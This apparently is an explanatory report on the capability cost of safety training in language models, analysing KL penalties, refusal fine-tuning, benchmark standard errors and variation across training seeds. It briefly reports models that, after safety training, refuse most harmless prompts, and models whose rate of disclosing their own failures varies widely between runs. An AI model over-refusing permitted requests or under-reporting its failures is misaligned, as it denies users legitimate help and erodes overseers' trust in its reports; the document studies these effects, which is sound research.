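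The penalty's effect also depends on the text it is calculated on. Kaczér and colleagues calculated it on the customer's own training data, where it directly opposes the new answers. Soligo (2025) instead penalized changes in the model's behavior in other domains, and the model could then learn narrow bad behavior without becoming misaligned in general. *Selective Generalization*, an online research report, found that a KL penalty on separate alignment data outperformed more sophisticated methods, though some tradeoff between capability and alignment remained. If distance is the cause, calculating the penalty on text other than the exercises should restore much of the lost arithmetic performance, but neither Soligo nor *Selective Generalization* tested that task.

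### The angle between safety and a task

The one-token formula concerns failure to learn something new. Young offers a theory of how safety training changes skills that a model already has. The activations at one layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and that each task has a direction of its own, along which a small shift raises the task's score fastest. If α is the angle between them, the task's tax rate is

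τ = cos² α

Safety training can shift the activations by at most *B*, which depends on the KL penalty. The largest safety gain that leaves the task's score unchanged is *B*√(1 − τ).

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety available with the task's score held fixed | Change in the task's score if the whole shift goes toward safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 0.03 | 0.98*B* | +0.17*B* |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.50*B* | +0.87*B* |
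| 150° | 0.75 | 0.50*B* | −0.87*B* |

When the two directions are 80 degrees apart, they are nearly perpendicular, and a developer can get almost all of the safety gain without changing task performance. At 30 degrees, holding task performance fixed halves the possible safety gain.

The last column shows a problem with using the tax rate to predict losses. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so 30 and 150 degrees get the same rate. Under Young's own definitions, though, a shift toward safety raises the task's score at 30 degrees and lowers it at 150. Young nevertheless describes angles near zero as the case where safety reduces capability the most. To predict which tasks will get worse, a developer needs the signed cosine.

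The theory also makes strong assumptions. It requires safety and skills to correspond to straight directions, and it uses one average shift to represent the effect on every input. It holds only for small changes, since the directions may turn as training moves the model further. Young applies the theory to several earlier results, including those of Niu and colleagues, but says the fits are not evidence for it, because any model with an adjustable degree of conflict would fit those results too.

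Young's predictions are more informative but have not yet been tested directly. A researcher could measure the angles before safety training and check whether they correctly rank the tasks by loss. The theory also predicts that the tax on arithmetic and translation should shrink as models get wider, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry should level off, because those skills overlap with what safety training has to control.

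The closest existing test is of steering, which is applied while a model is running rather than during training. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered each of seven behaviors, such as flattery and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj measured the effect on each of the other six and compared it with the cosine between the directions for the two behaviors. Over 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation was 0.29 with the signs kept and 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, without them. Squaring the cosines ranks them in the same order as dropping their signs, so the squared cosine would have been almost no help in predicting the size of the side effects.

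These side effects also varied by layer and were strongest a little before the middle of the network. Raj's experiment can't refute Young's prediction, because it involved no safety training and measured side effects on other behaviors rather than on skills. But it gives a reason to expect the angles to be weak predictors.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question whether a separate safety direction exists. For five open models, they found the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness than keeping an equally large random part. When the fine-tuning data mixed mathematics with harmful answers,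 removing the part along those directions reduced both the skill and the harmfulness. Any training along these directions seems to have a large effect.

This is compatible with the small losses that Niu and colleagues achieved. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the directions that ordinary alignment uses, whereas Niu and colleagues' null-space method avoids most of the directions that other tasks depend on. Niu and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which they saw as pulling the model back toward a less safe reference, so a penalty on distance from that reference can't explain the remaining losses.

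### Rare cases in an average objective

Training usually minimizes the average loss over all examples. A change that lowers the loss by 0.01 on 99% of the examples improves the average even if it raises the loss by 0.9 on the remaining 1%. When a constraint leaves the model less able to fit every example, training can therefore worsen performance on rare cases with little effect on the average. The best evidence for this comes from image classifiers under constraints unrelated to safety training.

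Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they tested whether pruning changed its accuracy by more or less than it changed overall accuracy.

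| Weights removed | Overall accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | |
| 30% | 76.5 | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0 | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6 | 637 |

At the 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance, so the 68 classes that changed when 30% of the weights were removed are weak evidence. The counts at 50% and 70% are far higher than chance would produce, although overall accuracy had fallen by less than 2 points. Some classes did better than the average class, but the losses were larger than the gains. Storing the weights as 8-bit whole numbers, another way of compressing the network, gave the same overall accuracy as removing 30% of them but changed 119 classes.

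Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of photographs, so the rare cases here are unusual photographs more than rare classes. Hooker and colleagues picked out images that the pruned and unpruned networks typically classified differently, and asked 85 people to describe a sample. About 44% of these images required a choice between similar categories, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. They were also about twice as likely to have a wrong or inadequate label. Even the unpruned networks were only about 40% accurate on them. Difficulty and rarity are therefore hard to separate in this experiment, and some of the apparent losses may be disagreements with a bad label.

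Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can influence a model, so that the model reveals little about the people in its data. The usual method clips each example's gradient (the correction it makes to the weights) to a maximum length and then adds random noise. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) controlled rarity directly by training a network to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. The other digits kept about 6,000 examples each.

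| Training | Accuracy on 2 (%) | Accuracy on 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99 | 97 |
| With clipping and noise | 98 | 77 |

Private training lowered accuracy by 1 point on the common digit and by 20 points on the rare one, eight. Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on eights at 93%, so the two together lowered it far more than their separate effects would suggest. Each batch of 256 examples contained only two or three eights. In ordinary training, their large gradients made up for their small number. Clipping removed that advantage, and the noise then obscured much of the remaining signal.

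Rarity did not always lead to a loss. In a separate experiment on wildlife photographs, reptiles were relatively rare, yet the models did well on them with or without privacy. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* that pruning networks that classify faces can also reduce performance for particular social groups.

These results carry over to a KL penalty only in part. Pruning takes away capacity and differential privacy limits the influence of each example, while a KL penalty does neither. If a task makes up a share *w* of the training data, and the penalty applies to the same data, the task contributes

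*w* × [−ln *q* + λ × KL]

to the total. The share multiplies both terms, so in the one-token calculation it has no effect on the best *q*. A rare task could still suffer if it competes with common ones for the same weights or if training ends early. It could also suffer when the penalty applies to other text, because the benefit of learning the task then shrinks with *w* and the penalty does not.

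Rarity is also a poor explanation for the altered arithmetic. The altered exercises were the model's entire fine-tuning set, so they were not rare in training. Faroese is rare in pretraining data, but the penalized model still learned it. Rarity is a better explanation when a developer mixes safety examples with general data, or protects old skills with a small sample that leaves some of them out.

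### Choosing the tasks to test

If a constraint harms performance more on tasks that require the model to move further from the reference model, the tasks to test are those that contradict what the reference model has learned, such as a programming language that gives familiar operators new meanings, or a company code in which "closed" means "awaiting payment". A developer can find these tasks before training by running the reference model over the correct answers and looking for the least likely tokens, since an average over the whole answer could hide a single critical token. If distance is the cause, there is little reason to worry about tasks that the reference model already does well.

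Young's theory predicts that a safety constraint will most harm existing skills whose directions run against the safety direction. A sensible test would measure cosines with the safety direction at several layers, and include both tasks with strongly negative cosines and tasks with cosines near zero, to check whether the angles predict the harm. If Young's scaling prediction holds, persuasive writing and chemistry deserve more attention in larger models than arithmetic does.

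To cover rare cases, the tests should include uncommon languages, formats and subjects, with enough items in each to give a separate score. They should also include cases that are easy to confuse with common ones, because the reptile example shows that choosing by frequency alone can miss affected cases.

One experiment could separate the effects of distance and rarity. A researcher would train a model on altered arithmetic alone, and again with the same exercises as 1% of a larger mixture, each time with and without a KL penalty on the training data. Every run would need to include the same number of altered arithmetic exercises, counting repeats. If distance is the cause, the penalty should lower performance on altered arithmetic by about the same amount in both settings. A much larger drop in the mixture would suggest that rarity is the cause.

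## What one run on a small test can show

Even a well-chosen task gives an unreliable estimate of the cost if its test has too few questions, because a few lucky or unlucky answers can move the score by several points. For example, the experiment that introduced the term "safety tax" measured reasoning on three tests, one with only 30 problems, and trained each model once on each set of safety data.

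### Refusal training and reasoning scores

In *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its makers had trained an ordinary chat model on long worked solutions, which improved its reasoning but also made it much more likely to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. In one version of the set, the same brief reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", came before every refusal. In the other, from the SafeChain dataset, long reasoning came before each refusal.

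They tested the models on AIME 2024 (a high-school mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500. They also counted harmful answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table converts their reasoning scores from percentages to numbers of correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024, of 30 | GPQA, of 198 | MATH-500, of 500 | Average score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
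| Chat model | 5 | 80 | 326 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 12 | 116 | 458 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After short refusals | 4 | 70 | 244 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After long-reasoning refusals | 9 | 102 | 437 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse on all three tests than the chat model it came from. Long-reasoning refusals halved the harmful answers and lowered the average by 7.1 points. On AIME, they lowered the score from 40% to 30%, a difference of only three problems.

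### Standard errors

A standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of similar questions. If a model answers a share *p*₁ of *n* questions correctly before safety training and *p*₂ after it, the standard error of the cost is roughly

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

For GPQA and long-reasoning refusals, the shares are 0.586 and 0.515 and *n* is 198, so the standard error of their difference is 5.0 points. If the training had no effect, the shares would still differ by more than two standard errors about 5% of the time.

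| Test | Cost of short refusals | Standard error | Ratio | Cost of long-reasoning refusals | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 23.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 42.8 | 2.6 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Average of the three | 30.9 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 1.6 |

The choice of questions can't explain the losses from short refusals on GPQA and MATH-500. The AIME loss is less certain than its ratio suggests, because the formula is only approximate for 30 problems. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about a 4% chance of a gap as large as 12 problems solved against 4 if the training had no effect.

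With long-reasoning refusals, the largest drop in score is the weakest evidence of a real loss. The AIME score fell 10 points, which is less than its standard error, while the MATH-500 score fell 4.2 points, which is more than twice its standard error. Even the MATH-500 result is only moderately strong evidence, because with three tests there is about a 14% chance that at least one score would change by more than two standard errors by luck.

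The average of the three scores makes the evidence look weaker than it is. It gives AIME's 30 problems the same weight as MATH-500's 500, and AIME contributes 84% of the average's variance (the square of its standard error). If every question counts equally, the model's correct answers fell from 586 to 548 out of 728. This is a loss of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 in the average, and most of it comes from MATH-500. The loss of 38 questions is 2.7 times its standard error of 14, so long-reasoning refusals probably did lower this model's performance.

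Huang and colleagues measured the safety gain much more precisely because the safety test had 1,000 prompts. Long-reasoning refusals cut harmful answers by 29.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

### More models and a second measurement

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA part of the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model.

| Model | GPQA questions lost after short refusals | GPQA questions lost after long-reasoning refusals |
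|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 46 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30 | 2 |
| LIMO-32B | 29 | 16 |

The standard error of each entry is about 10 questions. Short refusals lower all three models' scores by at least 14 points, or about three standard errors, so that loss is well supported. Long-reasoning refusals lower scores by 1 to 8 points, and none of these three drops is clearly distinguishable from chance.

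Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, which would make them familiar. That may be right, but the smallest and largest losses differ by only about one standard error, so the true loss could be the same for all three models. The long-reasoning refusals did not make LIMO safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

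These standard errors cover only the choice of questions, not the variation between training runs, which takes more than one run to estimate. Huang and colleagues' training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so they could have repeated it quickly, although testing also takes time.

A later paper shows how much a measurement can change when it is repeated. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on the same short refusals, with the same learning rate and number of passes.

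| Correct answers | Huang and colleagues, before | After | Xie and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, of 30 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| GPQA, of 198 | 116 | 70 | 119 | 70 |
| MATH-500, of 500 | 458 | 244 | 463 | 372 |

The GPQA results nearly match, but MATH-500 scores fell by 42.8 points in the first measurement and 18.2 in the second. Both teams used the same questions, and the standard error in the first experiment was only 2.6 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap. The two training runs may have produced different models, or the teams may have tested them differently. Xie and colleagues limited each answer to 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning, and used another language model to mark it.

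The same model's AIME scores before safety training differ by four problems, which is more than the three-problem drop that long-reasoning refusals appeared to cause.

### Questions lost and gained

A net loss of 14 questions on GPQA could mean that the model failed 40 questions it used to get right and gained 26 it used to get wrong. The average shows only the difference, but a customer who relied on any of those 40 would notice.

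In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) counted such changes in a model learning from its own solutions. This was not safety training, but the counting works the same way. Qwen3-8B wrote several solutions to each training problem, and they trained it on solutions that reached the right answer. They tested it on 1,163 separate mathematics problems before and after three rounds of training, drawing 128 answers to each. They counted a problem as initially solved if at least half of the answers were right before training. An unsolved problem became solved only if that share rose to at least 59%, and a solved problem became unsolved only if it fell below 41%.

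The share of correct answers rose from 55.0% to 60.6%. The model gained 149 problems and lost 106.

To see how many changes would appear without training, Xu and colleagues ran the untrained model through the same series of tests. It typically "gained" 10 problems and "lost" 8, so chance accounts for only a small part of the trained model's changes. For 58 of the 106 lost problems, the share of correct answers also fell by more than the untrained model's share changed on any problem. The counts would be lower on an ordinary benchmark, because Xu and colleagues picked problems that the model solved about half the time, where a small change can easily alter the result. On 200 problems from MATH-500, the same method gained two and lost one.

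With a single answer to each question, such counts are much less reliable. When Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model twice on those 200 problems, always taking its most probable next token, it appeared to lose nine and gain six. This happened mainly because the server handled many requests at once, which can slightly change the arithmetic inside the model. On one geometry problem, the two answers were identical for their first 1,523 characters, then one reached the correct 180 degrees and the other reached 120. A researcher looking for lost questions should therefore also test the unchanged model twice.

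### Comparing the same questions

The standard errors so far treat the two models as if each had answered its own set of questions. In fact both answered the same ones, which allows a more precise comparison. A very hard question that both models fail, or an easy one that both get right, says nothing about the difference between them. Only the questions that changed matter. If the model lost *b* questions and gained *c* out of *n*, the cost is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

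√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

The table applies this to GPQA, where the model answered 14 fewer questions correctly after training on refusals with long reasoning. The splits are invented because Huang and colleagues published only the totals.

| Lost | Gained | Standard error (questions) | Ratio of loss to standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 24 | 10 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
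| 34 | 20 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 54 | 40 | 9.6 | 1.5 |

This formula would give the earlier ratio of 1.4 if about half of all the questions had changed. Two versions of the same model probably agree more often than that, so the GPQA evidence for a loss may be stronger than it looked. Anyone with the marked answers could check this without running another test.

In a real example from Xu and colleagues, their trained model gained 25 correct answers and lost 11 on 200 general-knowledge questions, a net rise of 7 percentage points. The paired standard error is 3.0 points, and a paired test gives a *p*-value of 0.029. Without the pairing, the standard error would be about 4.8 points and the gain would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

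Pairing removes the noise from some questions being harder than others, but random variation in the answers and in training remains. When Xu and colleagues gave the same questions to the same two models again, the gain was only 2 points. Training with different seeds added more uncertainty. For one training method, the ratio of lost to gained problems varied across three seeds about three times as widely as expected from an interval based on the problems alone.

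### Safety data in the model's own words

Several papers from 2026 report a smaller tax than Huang and colleagues found. Xie and colleagues argue that ordinary safety data harms reasoning because another model or a person wrote it, so that training pulls the model away from its usual way of writing. They asked the model to rephrase each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the result. For s1.1-32B and short refusals, the scores were:

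| Test (questions) | Before | Original data | Rephrased data | Remaining cost | Ratio to standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 26.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| GPQA (198) | 60.1 | 35.4 | 47.0 | 13.1 | 2.6 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 92.6 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 94.1 | 58.1 | 88.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

Rephrasing removed more than half of the average loss, but the remaining losses on GPQA, MATH-500 and GSM8K are larger than the choice of questions can explain. The model also gave safe answers to only 82.0% of 250 jailbreak prompts, compared with 91.6% when trained on the original data, a gap of about three standard errors. Some of the recovered reasoning performance may therefore come from weaker safety training.

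Xie and colleagues got a better result on the smaller s1.1-7B by combining rephrased data with a form of LoRA. Safe answers rose from 38.3% to 98.7% on average, while the average reasoning score went from 57.8 to 59.2. On one of the tests, the 12,032-question knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the score fell by 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.6. A loss of more than about 1.7 points on that test is therefore unlikely for this model. A 30-problem test could not set nearly so tight a limit. The same kind of training with the original data also preserved reasoning, but it left the average share of safe answers at 38.3%, so we can learn little from it about how making the model safer affects its reasoning.

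In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own safety data from the start. They told the model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then kept the responses that a safety filter accepted. They also used LoRA, and drew eight answers to each test question. For Qwen3 1.7B, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 52.7% to 28.7%, and the average reasoning score fell from 64.9 to 64.4. The largest loss on any of the four reasoning tests was 1.2 points on GPQA, well within the noise.

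Sampling several answers to each problem can make the same loss much more informative. When Lee and colleagues trained this model on SafeChain, its AIME score fell by 10 points, the same drop as in Huang and colleagues' experiment. But Lee and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of the 30 problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 107 to 83 out of 240. Random variation in the answers gives this loss a standard error of at most 4.4 points, so the loss is probably real for this trained model on these 30 problems. It is still weak evidence about other competition problems, because more answers to the same problems don't show how the model would do on different ones.

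Training on short refusals lowered this model's reasoning score by only 0.9 points, compared with the 31 points that Huang and colleagues reported. Using LoRA may explain much of the difference. But the trained model refused 61.6% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 1.2%. Mou and colleagues found the same side effect.

### Verifiable rewards

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Another language model scored each response for safety, for usefulness and for whether the reasoning matched the answer. Training also included mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. At each step, the method compares the safety gradient *g*ₛ with the reasoning gradient *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, meaning that *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ is negative, it replaces the safety gradient with

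*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

This removes the part that would worsen reasoning. The guarantee holds only for very small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training data. Larger steps can still make reasoning worse.

Sun, Liu and colleagues describe the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, and average general performance fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The standard error of that fall is about 3 points, mostly because AIME is again one of the tests, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 6. The largest fall was on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.8% to 33.7%. Those percentages match 66 and 56 solved problems out of 166. The difference is 1.1 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but a serious loss is also possible.

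In a 14-billion-parameter model, the average rose by 0.5 points while the MMLU score fell from 67.7 to 64.6. How much that fall matters depends on the number of questions. It would be about five standard errors with 12,000 questions, but only about one with 500. The gains that outweighed it in the average were small in absolute terms, and the AIME gain was a single problem.

The evidence that the gradient correction protects reasoning is also weak. When Sun, Liu and colleagues left out the correction for the 7-billion-parameter model, its MATH-500 score was 2.5 points (1.4 standard errors) lower, and it solved two fewer programming problems.

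## How the cost differs between training runs

Most of the costs described so far come from one training run each, and a developer who trained again could get a different result. Repeating the training with a new seed sometimes changes a score by less than a point and sometimes by twenty or more. Most researchers who have measured this variation used models trained without a safety constraint. But a cost is the difference between two scores, so variation in either score affects the cost.

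The seed controls different things in different kinds of training. In pretraining, it sets the starting value of every weight and how the text is split into batches. In fine-tuning, nearly all the weights come from an existing model, so the seed mostly sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any weights the developer adds, such as those of a LoRA adapter. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which answers the model samples, and because the model learns from its own answers, a small early difference can grow. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that even runs with the same seed and data order could end up behaving differently when only low-level details of the computer's arithmetic changed.

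Runs can differ in two ways. In ordinary scatter, every run lands a little above or below a typical score. In the other pattern, most runs reach about the same score and an occasional one fails badly. A standard deviation doesn't distinguish the two. If a share *f* of runs fail, and each failed run ends *d* points below the rest, then

average loss = *f* × *d*, and standard deviation = *d* × √(*f*(1 − *f*))

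If one training run in twenty loses 40 points and the others lose none, the average loss is 2 points and the standard deviation is 8.7, but no run loses either amount.

### Failed runs of BERT

Much of the early evidence comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 340-million-parameter version of BERT 2,100 times on four classification tasks. Between runs on the same task, they changed only two random seeds. One set the order of the training data, and the other set the starting values of the final layer, which has 0.0006% of the model's weights. They tried all 625 combinations of 25 data orders and 25 sets of starting values on three tasks, and 225 combinations on the largest task.

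| Task | Training examples | Score from always giving the commonest answer | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | 2,500 | 53 | 6.9 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 3,700 | 75 | 6.1 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 8,600 | 0 | 10.1 |
| SST (positive or negative reviews) | 67,000 | 51 | 0.3 |

On RTE and MRPC, the scores formed two groups, one of them close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Data order and starting values contributed about equally to the variation. Some seeds were consistently better than others, and one set of starting values ranked in the top three on all four tasks. On RTE and MRPC, a run with the worst starting values or data order was more likely to fail than to beat guessing.

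In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested two common explanations for such failures, small datasets and forgetting. They counted a run as failed if its final accuracy was no better than always giving the most common answer. In failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss from giving two answers equal probability, so the model had not learned even its training examples. It had also forgotten some of its pretraining, but Mosbach and colleagues see this as a result of the failed training rather than its cause.

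To test the effect of dataset size, they cut the training sets of three tasks to 1,000 examples and trained with 25 seeds on each. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, only one run failed across the three tasks. The small datasets had caused failures mainly by making training shorter.

In the failed runs, the corrections that reached the lower layers were too small to change them much. Taking smaller steps at the start of training, or smaller steps throughout and more of them, made training far more stable. Ordinary variation between runs remained, because runs that fitted the training data equally well still performed differently on new examples. A safety constraint also changes how training proceeds, so it could cause or prevent this kind of failure, and either would affect its measured cost.

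Failures like these probably still occur with later models. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation ranged from 0.07 points on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same, to 18.2 points on one version of RTE, where the average accuracy was 69.6%. Always choosing the less common answer on RTE scores about 47%, and the same model averaged 84.0% on the study's other version of RTE. Two failed runs at 47.3% and three good ones at 84.5% would give the reported mean and standard deviation.

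Runs with similar accuracy can also give different answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was only 0.24 points, yet two runs typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Zhou and colleagues cite MRPC as a more extreme case, reporting that pairs of runs were both right on only 52% of its questions although the average accuracy was 90%. The 52% figure can't be correct, because two models that are each right on 90% of the same questions must both be right on at least 80%.

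### One Greek reasoning model trained three times

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they trained a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After several weeks of comparing training sets and methods, they retrained one configuration and changed only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the LoRA add-on. Each model answered the same 1,000 questions by always taking its most probable next token, so neither the choice of questions nor random sampling explains the differences. The original model scored 77.2.

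| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Cost against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 8.5 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 0.8 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a gap of 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds, which was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

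The average covers mathematics, common sense and logic. If it weights them equally, mathematics and common sense together averaged 86.2, 85.3 and 87.6 in the three runs, so nearly all of the drop came from logic. Each logic question has three possible answers, "true", "false" and "unknown". Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace the swings on this test to a shift in how readily the model answers "unknown". In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements the model labeled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, but didn't change its results on the other two kinds of statement. The logic score averages the three kinds, so that change alone lowers it by about 22 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore describe the shift as a change in the model's default answer, not a loss of reasoning ability. This distinction would help a developer repair the model, but it wouldn't help a user who needed the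 right answer.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the low run looks more like an occasional failure than like ordinary scatter. The scores give this some support, because if they followed a bell curve, two of three runs would be this close together, relative to their distance from the third, only about 4% of the time. But a pattern noticed after seeing the scores is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance, and one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The standard deviation of 4.4 points is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, and even that interval assumes a bell curve.

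Other measures barely differed between the runs. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. A developer who checked only these two measures would have had no reason to prefer one run over another.

### Outliers in pretraining and under DPO

Pretraining seems to produce few failures, at least in small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that accuracy was mostly consistent within each size. Two runs, both at 410 million parameters, were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in training error), which developers can see during training without running benchmarks. As with BoolQ, seeds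 with similar accuracy gave different answers. On two sets of science questions, their agreement at the end of training was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

The seed may matter more at some settings of a penalty than at others. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of β, the strength of its KL penalty. Pollanen tested each model on 14 short questions, measuring how much more likely it was to produce the right answer than a wrong one. In Mistral 7B, this margin, averaged over three logic questions, was positive at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and negative at the other ten. Pollanen describes this as a sharp transition in the model's abilities.

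The main sweep used one seed for each value of β, and repeated runs make the transition look less certain. At a β of 0.006, five seeds gave a standard deviation of about 0.13 in Mistral's logic margin. The sweep's three positive margins were 0.16, 0.04 and 0.15, and a β of 0.009, between the first two, gave −0.06. Differences of this size could be due to chance. Five runs that Pollanen trained at 0.010 for a separate experiment had an average margin of 0.29, compared with 0.04 in the sweep. The broader pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because margins at the lowest values of β fell to −0.65. LLaMA 2 7B had a standard deviation of about 0.02 at a β of 0.006, so a β that makes one model sensitive to the seed may not have that effect on another.

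Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preference data, but in Rafailov and colleagues' formula it means a stronger penalty, so the losses at high β would be evidence against the penalty. The sweep also can't measure the cost of the penalty itself, because it compares different penalty strengths and includes no matching unconstrained run.

### Variation in safety

The safety gained can also vary between runs, and it has to be read alongside the cost. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on datasets of ordinary instructions, with safety-related examples removed. They repeated the fine-tuning five times for each model and dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled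 73% of the requests in one run and 82% in another.

Fraser and colleagues attribute this gap to the seed, but the models' answers were also sampled with some randomness. With 440 requests, this gives each model's score a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five identical models would typically differ by no more than about 4.7 points from best to worst. The observed gap was nearly twice as large, but it was also the most extreme in the experiment, so randomness in the answers probably contributed more to it than usual. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every combination, so one run would have shown the direction of the effect but could have given a poor estimate of its size.

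Some kinds of safety behavior vary much more between training runs than ability does. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* describes 20 runs of the same reinforcement learning procedure on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The models solved similar shares of their tasks, but the rate at which they disclosed failures varied 3.9 times as much as the solve rate. The paper explains that a reward for the final outcome puts little pressure on how a model reports failure, so small random differences can grow. In its experiments with larger models, the solve rate varied more too, so the contrast was less clear.

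Variation across training runs can reverse a comparison between two training methods. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares reinforcement learning that rewards accuracy with reinforcement learning that rewards faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. It measures how much a model's stated reasoning affects its behavior. The measured effects were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with the accuracy reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with the faithfulness reward. The faithfulness reward has the higher average, but comparing only one run of each would favor the accuracy reward in two of the nine possible pairings and produce a tie in another.

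In RLHF, results also vary by chance because of the reward model, which is trained before the language model's final training starts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy on familiar data. Their scores often disagreed on unfamiliar data, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining seeds. A language model trained against one of them became closely tuned to its preferences, and the disagreement among the reward models tended to grow during training. To measure how much the whole procedure varies, a developer therefore has to retrain the reward model as well as repeat the last stage of RLHF.

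### Studies in which scores barely moved

Other experiments found little variation. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a form of reinforcement learning that shortens a model's reasoning. It was compared with ordinary GRPO on two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of average accuracy was between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

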